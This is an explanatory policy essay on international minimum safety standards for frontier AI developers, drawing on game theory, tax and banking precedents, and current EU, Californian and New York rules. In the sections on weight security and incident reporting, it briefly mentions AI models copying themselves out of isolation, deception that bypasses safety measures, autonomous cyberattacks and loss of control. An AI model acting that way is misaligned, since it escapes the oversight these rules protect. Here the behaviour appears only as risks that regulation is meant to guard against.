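# International minimum standards as a remedy for races to the bottom in AI

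## What an international minimum standard is and why it is proposed for AI

An international minimum standard, usually called a floor for short, is a requirement that every participating state agrees to impose on the companies it regulates, though each may require more. States have agreed on floors for the taxation of multinational companies, the financial strength of banks and the construction of ships. Researchers have proposed such floors for frontier AI since 2023, and the heads of some AI companies have done so more recently. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that train them.

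Hosting a leading AI company brings a country jobs, tax revenue and influence, so a government may loosen its safety rules to attract or keep one. If other governments follow, all of them can end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. An international minimum standard would limit how far any participating government could loosen its rules.

### Regulatory competition, arbitrage and the race to the bottom

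Regulatory competition means that governments use their rules, as they use taxes and subsidies, to win business from one another. It can be harmless, as when a state scraps an unnecessary form. Companies may respond with regulatory arbitrage, which Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe as shifting an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to sell to customers in the original country. Their example is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" defence in copyright law. European readers could then use the service, although European copyright law did not apply to the scanning. A race to the bottom follows if governments respond to such moves by loosening their rules one after another.

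A frontier developer chooses where to train its next model, where to incorporate and where to release. Training, the computation that produces the model, can happen in any data centre with enough specialised chips, and the resulting file can serve customers anywhere. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but copyright is territorial, and Lancieri and colleagues treat it as an open question whether EU copyright law covers training elsewhere. A developer therefore has some reason to train outside the EU and sell inside it. Developers could likewise avoid a safety rule that covered only training within a state's territory by training elsewhere.

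Governments can compete over where companies incorporate. Ireland long presented itself as a low-tax, low-regulation base within the EU. As technology companies settled there, paying high salaries and raising exports, the Irish government had growing reason to accommodate them, while other EU countries bore part of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched the incentives. A mid-sized country can also fear that companies will leave. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, lists this among the arguments against regulating frontier developers, because the United Kingdom's limited market leaves it open to "regulatory flight".

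Release is the last of the three decisions. The United States has pushed developers to submit models for testing a month before release, and the United Kingdom runs its own tests through its AI Security Institute, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* (2026). A developer that disliked both arrangements could release its model somewhere else first, and if anyone could download it, it would still reach American and British users. A developer could also withhold models from a market, as Apple and Meta did in Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. This is withdrawal rather than arbitrage, because the company gives up the customers, but it pressures the government just as effectively.

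In many industries, a state that loosens its safety rules bears much of the resulting harm itself, but with frontier AI it may not. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that people can access many models online from any country, that someone could release an AI-designed pathogen far from where it was designed, and that AI-written propaganda or fraudulent email can target people anywhere. The host state keeps most of the gain from lax rules, while other countries bear a good part of the risk.

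*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a study of nine areas of AI policy, gives four reasons for international rules: regulatory arbitrage, cross-border harm, some governments' lack of capacity to regulate AI, and the cost of incompatible national rules. The last two would apply even if no government were loosening its rules, but they call for technical help and compatible paperwork more than for a binding minimum. The argument for a minimum standard in particular rests on the race to the bottom.

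It is unclear how strong that race is. Lancieri and colleagues see its beginnings in the push against AI safety laws, but they also describe evasion by companies as relatively rare. Abiri (2025) goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that investment flows towards regulated markets. He mainly criticizes a different motive for loosening rules, the fear in Washington and Beijing that the other side will pull ahead. That fear would persist even if no company threatened to move, and it creates an assurance problem. As Wagman (2026) puts it in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

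### How a floor differs from harmonisation, mutual recognition and pledges

Under full harmonisation, every state adopts the same rule, and none may be stricter or looser. The usual reason for it is to reduce companies' costs. Where rules differ, a company pays lawyers to work out what each country requires, builds several versions of its product and loses economies of scale, so large companies sometimes lobby for harmonisation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that multinational frontier developers will want some harmonisation. A minimum standard leaves part of that cost in place, since any state may still require more. It also lets states keep competing above the minimum. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation that hosted the negotiations on a global minimum tax, wrote in its *Two-Pillar Solution* (2021) that the tax "does not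 eliminate tax competition" but sets agreed limits on it.

A minimum standard may be more feasible than broad harmonisation of AI rules because it requires agreement on much less. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that broad harmonisation will happen, because governments disagree about the risks and regard leadership in AI as a matter of national security. States that cannot agree on privacy or copyright might still agree that nobody should release a model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. But governments that fear falling behind may resist even a short list of requirements.

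Mutual recognition means that each state accepts the other's approval of a product in place of its own. Marwala (2026), in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, recommends it for AI, so that a system certified under an accepted technical framework would not need certifying again in every country. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), international accreditation networks already vouch for certifiers and laboratories across borders, but they would have to extend their work to AI. By itself, mutual recognition can encourage a race to the bottom, because a developer can seek approval from the most lenient regulator and then sell everywhere. It is safe only if every approval meets a common minimum, and Marwala accordingly asks for mutual recognition of "core safety standards" rather than of all national rules.

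No state compels companies to keep a voluntary pledge. In 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, but finds that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Many developers have also written safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage risks as their models grow more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and most risk management in the industry remained voluntary.

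Companies can make pledges quickly, and later laws can use their wording, but outsiders see only what a company chooses to show. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, gives a small example from her work as an auditor. A university's chatbot, meant to answer general questions about the academic calendar, had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it but kept no official record, because no rule required one, and the problem was revealed only because the university had chosen to commission an audit. A company can also drop a pledge when a competitor does, which a minimum standard is supposed to prevent.

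### The four parts of a floor

Any minimum standard needs content, adoption, monitoring and enforcement. Suppose states agree on the biological-weapons test mentioned above. The content specifies which models the requirement covers, what the test consists of and what a developer must do if a model fails. Each state adopts the requirement by writing it into its own law and giving a regulator the power to apply it. For monitoring, the regulator has to check the developer, and somebody outside the state has to check the regulator. Enforcement is what other states do when a government has agreed to the standard but ignores violations.

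Trager and colleagues treat standard setting, monitoring and enforcement as separate tasks. Adoption should also be treated separately, because international bodies can seldom bind a company directly. They propose a new International AI Organization that would certify that states, not companies, regulate to the agreed standard, which they call jurisdictional certification. National regulators would deal with the developers, which should ease host states' fear of leaking industrial secrets. Participating states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could also withhold advanced chips from those countries.

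Other proposals include only some of these elements. August would require developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and undergo independent audits of their test environments as well as their released products. This proposal supplies content, but each country would decide whether to adopt it. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in the United States. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and later would have to pass the body's assessment to deploy in the American market. This proposal has content, monitoring and a strong means of enforcement, but only in one country. Hassabis hopes the framework would spur an international consensus. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads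 of Anthropic and OpenAI also favour outside testing and a body with international reach whose terms the United States would set.

Timing makes it harder to decide what a minimum standard should require. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof. An international standard makes this dilemma worse, because a mistake that many states have adopted together is harder to undo than a national one.

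### Three existing regimes

The global minimum tax is the closest precedent in purpose. Multinational companies had been shifting profits to low-tax countries, and governments had come under pressure to cut rates or offer incentives to compete for investment. The OECD's *Cross-border and international tax* calls this process a race to the bottom. In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories joined a plan that included a minimum tax, under which multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million would pay an effective rate of at least 15 per cent wherever they operate. The OECD expects the tax to raise around $150 billion a year.

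The Basel accords are international standards for banks, best known for setting how much of its own funds a bank must hold against losses. The central bank governors of ten countries set up the committee that writes them, at first to close gaps in the supervision of international banking. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial regulator KNF. Its aims are financial stability and a "level playing field" among internationally active banks. The Basel Committee (2018) defines its standards as "minimum requirements" that members may go beyond. Its decisions have no legal force, but many countries outside its membership have put them into national law.

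The maritime safety conventions set minimum standards for the construction, equipment and operation of merchant ships. Governments adopted the first version of the main convention in 1914, after the Titanic sank, and the version now in force dates from 1974, according to *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, published by the IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping. Shipowners can often choose the country in which they register a vessel, so shipping has long had a form of regulatory arbitrage.

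The minimum tax is the only one of the three that began as a remedy for a race to the bottom between governments. The bank rules were a response to gaps in supervision, and the shipping rules to a disaster at sea. Evidence that these rules made banks or ships safer would not by itself show that they stopped states from undercutting one another.

### Who the floor would bind

An international minimum standard legally binds states, which apply it to companies through national rules. Lancieri and colleagues observe that only a handful of companies have the data and chips to build general-purpose models, whereas tens of thousands adapt existing models to particular tasks. A standard for frontier AI could exempt the companies that only adapt models. Hassabis would set the threshold using regularly updated capability benchmarks and exempt start-ups and academics whose models fall below it. Covering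 so few companies makes inspection easier than it is for banks or ships, but it also means that each company matters a great deal to its host government.

AI developers rely on other firms for computing power. Nvidia is the leading designer of the chips used for training, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and cloud companies rent out data centres full of them. The minimum standard could require these suppliers to know and report who is running very large training jobs, or they could help enforce it by refusing service to developers that violate it.

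The host states are also few. An analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) separates "developer states", where companies build frontier models, from "deployer states", which are nearly all the others. Deployer states have little say over training, but they can regulate how people use a model within their borders, and together they make up a large market. The division may not last, since Trager and colleagues expect the knowledge needed to build such systems to spread. Their proposal is also limited to civilian AI. It excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, which are the part of the competition that governments care about most.

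Whether an international minimum standard could work for AI depends on questions that have already arisen under older regimes. Is there a race between states, and could a minimum standard stop it? What should the standard require of a frontier developer, and can it be worded so that an auditor could check compliance? Why would a government that profits from lax rules sign up, and who would check that it complied? If it did not, what action could other states take involving models, chips and cloud services, rather than ships in a harbour? Could the standard survive without the United States or China? And if states did agree on a minimum, what would keep it from becoming the most that any of them were willing to require?

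## Checking that there is a race a floor can stop

A floor is worth negotiating if governments keep their safety rules weaker than they would like because other governments do the same. Weak rules alone do not prove this. A government may have them because it thinks the risk is small, in which case it would gain nothing from an agreement that tightened everyone's rules. Before negotiating, a policymaker should ask what each government would do if it could count on the others, and what it gains by undercutting them.

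### A game with two states

Suppose two similar states host frontier developers, and each chooses strict or lax safety rules. The illustrative payoffs below combine jobs, tax revenue and safety. Each figure is what a state gets from its own choice, given the other state's choice.

| | Other state is strict | Other state is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 2 |
| Lax | 8 | 3 |

If the other state is strict, a state that loosens its rules attracts companies and raises its payoff from 6 to 8. If the other is lax, a strict state loses companies while much of the risk still reaches it from abroad, so it gets 2, and it would get 3 by loosening its rules too. Each state does better with lax rules whatever the other does, which makes lax rules a dominant strategy in game theory. Both states therefore choose them and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both stayed strict. A promise to stay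 strict would not help, because each state would gain 2 by breaking it while the other kept it.

Different payoffs would remove the race. If a state got only 5 by undercutting a strict neighbour, two strict states would have no reason to change. If two lax states got 7 each, they would be right to stay lax, and a floor would harm both.

Now suppose a strict state can penalise a lax one, for instance by closing its market to the other's models. A penalty above 2 reduces the payoff of 6 from undercutting enough that a state facing a strict neighbour prefers to be strict. But if both are lax, neither imposes the penalty, and both can remain at 3. One of them could change this by turning strict first and penalising the other until it followed, provided it could bear the loss in the meantime.

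When there are many states, a single one can rarely do that, because losing one market does a lax state little harm. Suppose a share *q* of the other states, weighted by market size, is strict, and together they impose a penalty of *Pq* on a lax state, so that *P* is the penalty when all of them are strict. A strict state then gets 2 + 4*q* and a lax one 3 + (5 − *P*)*q*, so strictness is the better choice once *q* exceeds 1/(*P* − 1), the critical mass that a floor needs. That share is a half when *P* is 3 and a quarter when *P* is 5. The calculation assumes that strict states would impose the penalty even though losing access to a leading model would hurt them too.

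### When the undercutting state gains from a floor

In the two-state game the states are alike, so both gain from mutual strictness. Economists who study tax competition have found that even a small state that relies on undercutting others does not necessarily lose from a floor.

*Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993) models two countries of different sizes that set their tax rates independently. The smaller country undercuts the larger because it has less revenue of its own to lose and more of its neighbour's to win. The smaller country is worse off if both then adopt a single rate anywhere between the two they had chosen, but both gain from a minimum rate in that range.

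A version with profit shifting shows why. Suppose companies earn profits of 100 in the large country and 50 in the small one, and both governments care only about revenue. For each percentage point by which the large country's tax rate exceeds the small one's, companies shift one-thirtieth of the large country's profits to the small country. Given the other's rate, each government then does best by setting 25 per cent in the large country and 20 per cent in the small one.

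| | Small country's rate | Large country's rate | Small country's revenue | Large country's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20% | 25% | 13.3 | 20.8 |
| Single rate | 22% | 22% | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| Minimum rate | 22% | 26% | 13.9 | 22.5 |

A single rate ends the inflow of profits that the small country depended on. Under a minimum, the large country loses fewer profits than before and can raise its rate to 26 per cent. The gap between the two rates shrinks only from five points to four, and the small country taxes the remaining inflow at a higher rate.

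Hebous and Keen (2022), in *Pareto-Improving Minimum Corporate Taxation*, extended the model to governments that also care about companies' after-tax income, and asked how high a minimum could go. A minimum just above the low-tax country's rate benefits that country if the high-tax country responds by raising its rate. Governments seem to respond to one another. In one study they cite, a one-point cut in the average foreign rate lowered an advanced country's rate by 0.34 to 0.67 points.

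If the low-tax country starts at a rate *r*, its preferred minimum is (3/2 − *x*)*r*, and it remains better off than without an agreement up to a minimum of 2(1 − *x*)*r*. The variable *x* is the value that the high-tax government places on its companies' gains from profit shifting, relative to tax revenue, and runs from 0 to 1/2. Starting from Ireland's 12.5 per cent, the low-tax country would prefer a minimum of 18.75 per cent if *x* is 0, and would gain from any minimum below 25 per cent. If *x* is 1/3, the preferred minimum falls to 14.6 per cent and the upper limit to 16.7 per cent. If *x* is 1/2, the high-tax country does not respond, and the low-tax country would not gain from any minimum.

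The low-tax country loses if the minimum is too high, and this is more likely when the countries are very unequal in size. It also loses if one country sets its rate first and the other follows. For example, a high-tax country that moves first can cut its own rate, knowing that the minimum stops its rival from cutting its rate in response. The temptation to cheat also grows as the minimum rises. In *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, Yasar (2025) changed another assumption in Kanbur and Keen's model by letting producer prices differ between the two countries, and found that a minimum could reduce a country's revenue.

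These results apply only partly to AI. Hebous and Keen study profits that companies move on paper and leave out real investment, whereas an AI developer may move researchers and data centres. A country that has to raise its tax rate also collects more from each unit of profit that stays, but one that has to tighten its safety rules gets only lower risk, and shares much of that benefit with the rest of the world. A lax host of AI companies would therefore probably gain less from a floor than these models suggest. Its best hope is that stricter countries respond by tightening further, which would let it keep part of its advantage.

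### The case for letting rules differ

Governments may simply want different levels of risk. One that expects AI to transform its health service may accept dangers that another would not, and a common minimum would override that choice. Lancieri and colleagues think separate national regimes could be a good outcome if companies can adapt their products cheaply, as they do for different consumer protection rules. This argument is convincing for harms that stay within one country, but much weaker for those that cross borders.

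Competition between states can also push governments to drop bad rules. A government that demands pointless paperwork may lose companies and reconsider, but a floor requiring the same paperwork would remove that pressure. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes using market forces to improve regulation, but through competition among private regulators rather than states. A government would still have to decide what those regulators must achieve, so the proposal needs its own minimum standard.

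A third objection is that large markets can pull standards up without any treaty. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state that led the United States on car emissions. Manufacturers that must meet a strict standard to sell in a big market have less reason to oppose it at home. The evidence from cars is fairly good. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* finds that developing countries that export cars to markets with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied 129 countries and found a race to the top, which she attributes to countries' efforts to stay competitive as exporters.

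The effect appears weaker outside product rules. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, examined what American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found at best a minor role for California. A likely reason is that a car has to meet the standards of any place it is sold, while a factory only has to meet local ones. By the same logic, a big market could raise standards more easily for models sold there than for training or for models used only internally.

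*The Brussels Effect* (2012), by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, describes and names a similar process in which companies apply European Union (EU) rules worldwide. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) gives five conditions for it. The jurisdiction needs a large market, capable regulators and the will to write strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical or unprofitable to make different versions for different places. Apple, for example, adopted the USB-C charging port worldwide after the EU required it.

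Frontier AI meets the last condition only partly. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so a developer that made its model safer for European customers would probably keep the improvement elsewhere. But it can easily switch off a feature in Europe or release the model there later. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that European rules will become the world standard for AI, because other governments consider the technology too important to let a foreign regulator set the terms. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank sceptical of regulation, objects to this kind of influence, warning that one state's restrictive AI law could become a national standard and burden commerce everywhere else.

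### Three races with different remedies

People use "AI race" to describe governments competing to attract companies, companies competing to build a technology first, and governments competing for a strategic lead. A floor most directly addresses the first. It can also help when companies in different countries race each other, but by itself it does little about governments' fear of losing a strategic lead.

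*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model of the race between companies. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team also has an enmity level *e*, which ranges from 0, where it does not mind a rival's success, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

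Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level, *s*, by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* times the enmity between teams, *e*. But the team also accepts more risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, rising to 80 per cent with five teams. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero.

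A legal minimum works well in this model. If a law required both teams to maintain a safety level of 0.9, the chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 10 per cent and each team would still have an even chance of winning. A national law could do this if both teams were in the same country. If they were in different countries, a law that applied to only one would put that team at a disadvantage, so its government would have reason to hesitate. An international floor would be useful in that case because it would apply to both teams.

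Armstrong and colleagues also found that the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when the two teams know each other's capabilities, because a close race encourages both to take risks. If a floor required developers to report their progress, reporting it confidentially to a regulator might therefore be safer than publishing it.

Later work has tested other remedies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a commitment by companies to share exceptionally large profits. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a longer race in which unsafe developers risk discovery at every step. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing all unsafe behaviour helps under some combinations of development speed and disaster risk but suppresses beneficial innovation under others.

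Governments seeking a strategic lead have a different motive. Abiri calls their reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues it depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation seriously slows development, and that the extra speed does more for security than the lost oversight. He disputes the first, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

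If governments believe in the Regulation Sacrifice anyway, the payoffs in the two-state game change. A government that expects leadership in AI to decide its security might value undercutting at 50 instead of 8, and a penalty would have to exceed 44 to stop it. Trade measures are unlikely to impose a penalty that large. Such a government needs either a reason to doubt that deregulation will give it a lead or a solution to the assurance problem between the United States and China.

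### Arbitrage against fragmentation

Governments that compete for companies can also protect themselves by extending their own rules abroad. Lancieri and colleagues describe this decision as a sequence. A government first regulates what happens on its territory, where it has police, courts and information. Companies then comply, leave the market or turn to arbitrage. If they turn to arbitrage, the government can tolerate it or apply its law to conduct abroad.

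The United States took the second course with the CLOUD Act of 2018. A court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to turn over to the FBI emails stored in Europe, so Congress required American companies to produce data wherever they kept it. The EU's AI Act likewise covers providers outside the EU if their systems affect the EU market.

Extending a law abroad reduces arbitrage, but it causes fragmentation when many governments do it. Companies then face overlapping and sometimes conflicting duties that they cannot escape by moving, and they lose economies of scale, which matter greatly for AI models. Governments therefore have to balance arbitrage against fragmentation. Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly fragmentation in AI, with occasional cooperation among countries that share interests.

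A floor could make this choice easier. If several governments required the same few tests, each could insist on them for foreign models without adding another set of duties. They would still need to trust one another's enforcement. In a shorter article on their research, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so kept it from enforcing the EU's data protection law. The law's text was the same across the EU, but Ireland could still compete by enforcing it leniently.

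It is still hard to say how many AI companies would relocate to avoid strict rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game-theoretic study of users, developers and regulators, accepts that companies may do this, but leaves competition between regulatory blocs for later research. There is no estimate for AI safety rules like the one for tax rates. Abiri cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. If the same is true of AI, many governments could tighten their rules alone and lose little.

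### A checklist for policymakers

A floor is likely to help when the following conditions hold.

1. **Governments want stricter rules than they dare to adopt alone.** The reasons officials give for weakening a bill are useful evidence. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 after companies appealed to the innovation race, according to Lancieri and colleagues, but a company's warning does not prove that it would leave.

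2. **Rules on sales cannot solve the problem.** A large market can often protect its own customers by setting conditions for selling there. It has more need of a floor against dangers that arise before a sale or without one, such as the theft of a model during development.

3. **Undercutting is mainly about attracting companies.** If a government is pursuing a military or strategic lead, negotiators should work first on ways for rivals to verify each other's restraint.

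4. **Enough of the market will take part.** The participants must be able to impose a cost greater than the gain from undercutting, and must be willing to bear their own share of that cost.

5. **Lax states have something to gain.** That may be lower risk at home, tighter rules among their competitors or a benefit written into the agreement. A modest floor will usually be easier for them to accept, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that a weak one can do harm. Its model lets a regulator apply a safety minimum to the general-purpose developer, to the specialist that adapts the model, or to both, so negotiators have to consider whom the floor covers as well as how strict it is.

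6. **States cannot easily compete in another way.** The global minimum tax has reshaped tax competition without ending it, as Koch, Ostermann and Spengel found in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (2026). Governments bound by an AI floor could still offer cheap electricity or subsidised data centres, which would leave the safety rules intact. Quietly lenient inspections would not.

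## Choosing what the floor would require of frontier developers

By December 2026 several governments had written rules for frontier developers, and those rules contain most of what negotiators might put in a floor. Duties that several governments already impose are easier to agree on, since fewer governments would have to change their laws. But a floor should also address harm that crosses borders and include the duties a government would be tempted to relax for a company it hosts.

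### Existing laws and pledges

The most detailed text is the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

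California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul found the version legislators first passed too vague, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes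 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks and to set up a system for responding to accidents. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is guidance rather than law. Both countries use roughly 10²⁶ operations as a marker for the most advanced systems, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

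Companies made pledges before most of these rules existed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of five leading developers and found that they had similar outlines but used different terms and procedures. California's legislature concluded that voluntary reporting was too inconsistent, and SB 53 made publishing a framework a legal duty.

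| Requirement | EU code | California and New York | South Korea, China and the Seoul pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Full text to the regulator, public summary where necessary | Required in both | Seoul: promised |
| Dangerous-capability tests before release | Required for four named risks | California: publish a summary of risk assessments, with tests of the developer's choosing | South Korea: assess and reduce risks. China: standards moving towards tests. Seoul: promised |
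| Protection of model weights | Detailed list of measures | California: describe security practices | Seoul: promised investment in security |
| Incident reports with a deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours | China: rapid reporting |
| Outside assessment | Required, with exceptions | California: disclose how far outsiders took part. New York: no audit duty | Seoul: where appropriate |
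| Whistleblower protection | An example of good practice | California: for safety staff. New York: left out | – |
| Ability to shut a model down | Withdraw or recall a model where necessary | California: in an earlier bill, then dropped | Seoul: no release above the company's own risk limit |

### Safety frameworks and tests

Publishing a safety framework is the easiest of these requirements to meet, because the leading developers already publish one and the laws let them remove trade secrets. By itself, it would do little to stop a race. SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A developer that saw a competitor drop a test could drop it too, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

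SB 53 forbids a large developer from violating its own framework while that framework is in force. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Penalties this small would deter violations mainly through publicity.

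The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk, state what protections each level calls for, and estimate when their models will reach the next level. But each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is, or how a test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm. A floor would therefore have to specify which risks every framework must cover and what a developer must do when a test reveals one of them.

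Tests before release address the harms that most clearly cross borders, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on another country's power grid. Under the EU code, testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. That is a serious delay for a company racing a competitor, so a government might well be tempted to waive it. The code reduces the burden by exempting models that resemble one already assessed and score no higher on relevant benchmarks.

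The American scheme for testing before release is still voluntary. GCSP notes that the executive order behind it, signed in June 2026, focuses on cybersecurity and rejects mandatory licensing. If the United States joined a floor, it would have to make at least part of this scheme mandatory.

Tests also have limits that a floor cannot remove. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that small changes to a prompt can change the results, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous use. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a test can rule out a danger more reliably than it can confirm one. A model that cannot answer questions about pathogens is unlikely to help someone make one, but a model that answers them well may still be no use in a laboratory. It therefore makes sense for a worrying result to lead to closer examination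 rather than an automatic ban.

A floor should also cover models that a company uses internally before releasing them or never releases, since conditions on sale do not apply to them. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The EU code applies its risk assessment to development and use as well as to sale.

### Stolen weights and incident reports

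A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals a copy of them can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The resulting harm may occur in any country, so protecting weights is a natural subject for a floor.

Under the EU code, developers keep a register of every copy of a model's weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, check the backgrounds of staff with access, and isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out. The code requires protection against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A foreign intelligence service could have far more people, time and money, and the code leaves developers to judge whether to expect an attack from one. SB 53 only requires developers to describe their security practices.

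Strong security is probably the most burdensome item in the table, since it requires equipment and staff and slows daily research. It also can't stop a developer from deliberately publishing its weights. Under the EU code, the security duty ends once the weights are published, and it doesn't apply to any model less capable than one people can already download. For openly released models, the floor has to rely mainly on testing before release.

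Incident reporting would be much less of a burden. GCSP proposes that companies notify authorities of a critical safety incident within about 72 hours, and compares this to practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. The proposed definition covers theft of weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards, deception that bypasses safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. Most of this definition is usable, but "behaviour outside intended limits" could include almost any chatbot error, and a regulator receiving thousands of such reports might miss an important one.

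The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that someone has stolen its weights, and nobody has yet come to harm. The 72-hour proposal would require a report by 4 March and the EU code by 6 March. California might get no report, because SB 53 counts stolen weights as a critical incident only if the theft results in death or injury. GCSP cites SB 53 as an example of a law that covers theft, but other governments would want a warning before the theft hurts anyone, while they could still prepare.

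A first report filed on a short deadline will be incomplete. Under the EU code, companies can therefore state what they do not yet know, but should then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code's two-day limit for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure is stricter than 72 hours, and a floor would let the EU keep it. To avoid duplicate paperwork, California can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, and countries that joined a floor could do the same for one another.

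Under existing rules, companies report to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, or to an American state government. A floor could also require the government that receives a report to warn the others. It would need to limit the detail in these warnings, because a full account of a security failure would help other attackers and could expose trade secrets.

### Outside assessors, employees and shutdown

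Outside assessment has less support in existing law. The EU code requires independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already found safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. New York's legislators gave up mandatory audits during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers object to the expense, the delay, and having to show outsiders their secrets. But an international floor needs outside assessment more than a national law does, because foreign governments have little reason to trust a company's account of its own tests, especially when the company's host government profits from its success.

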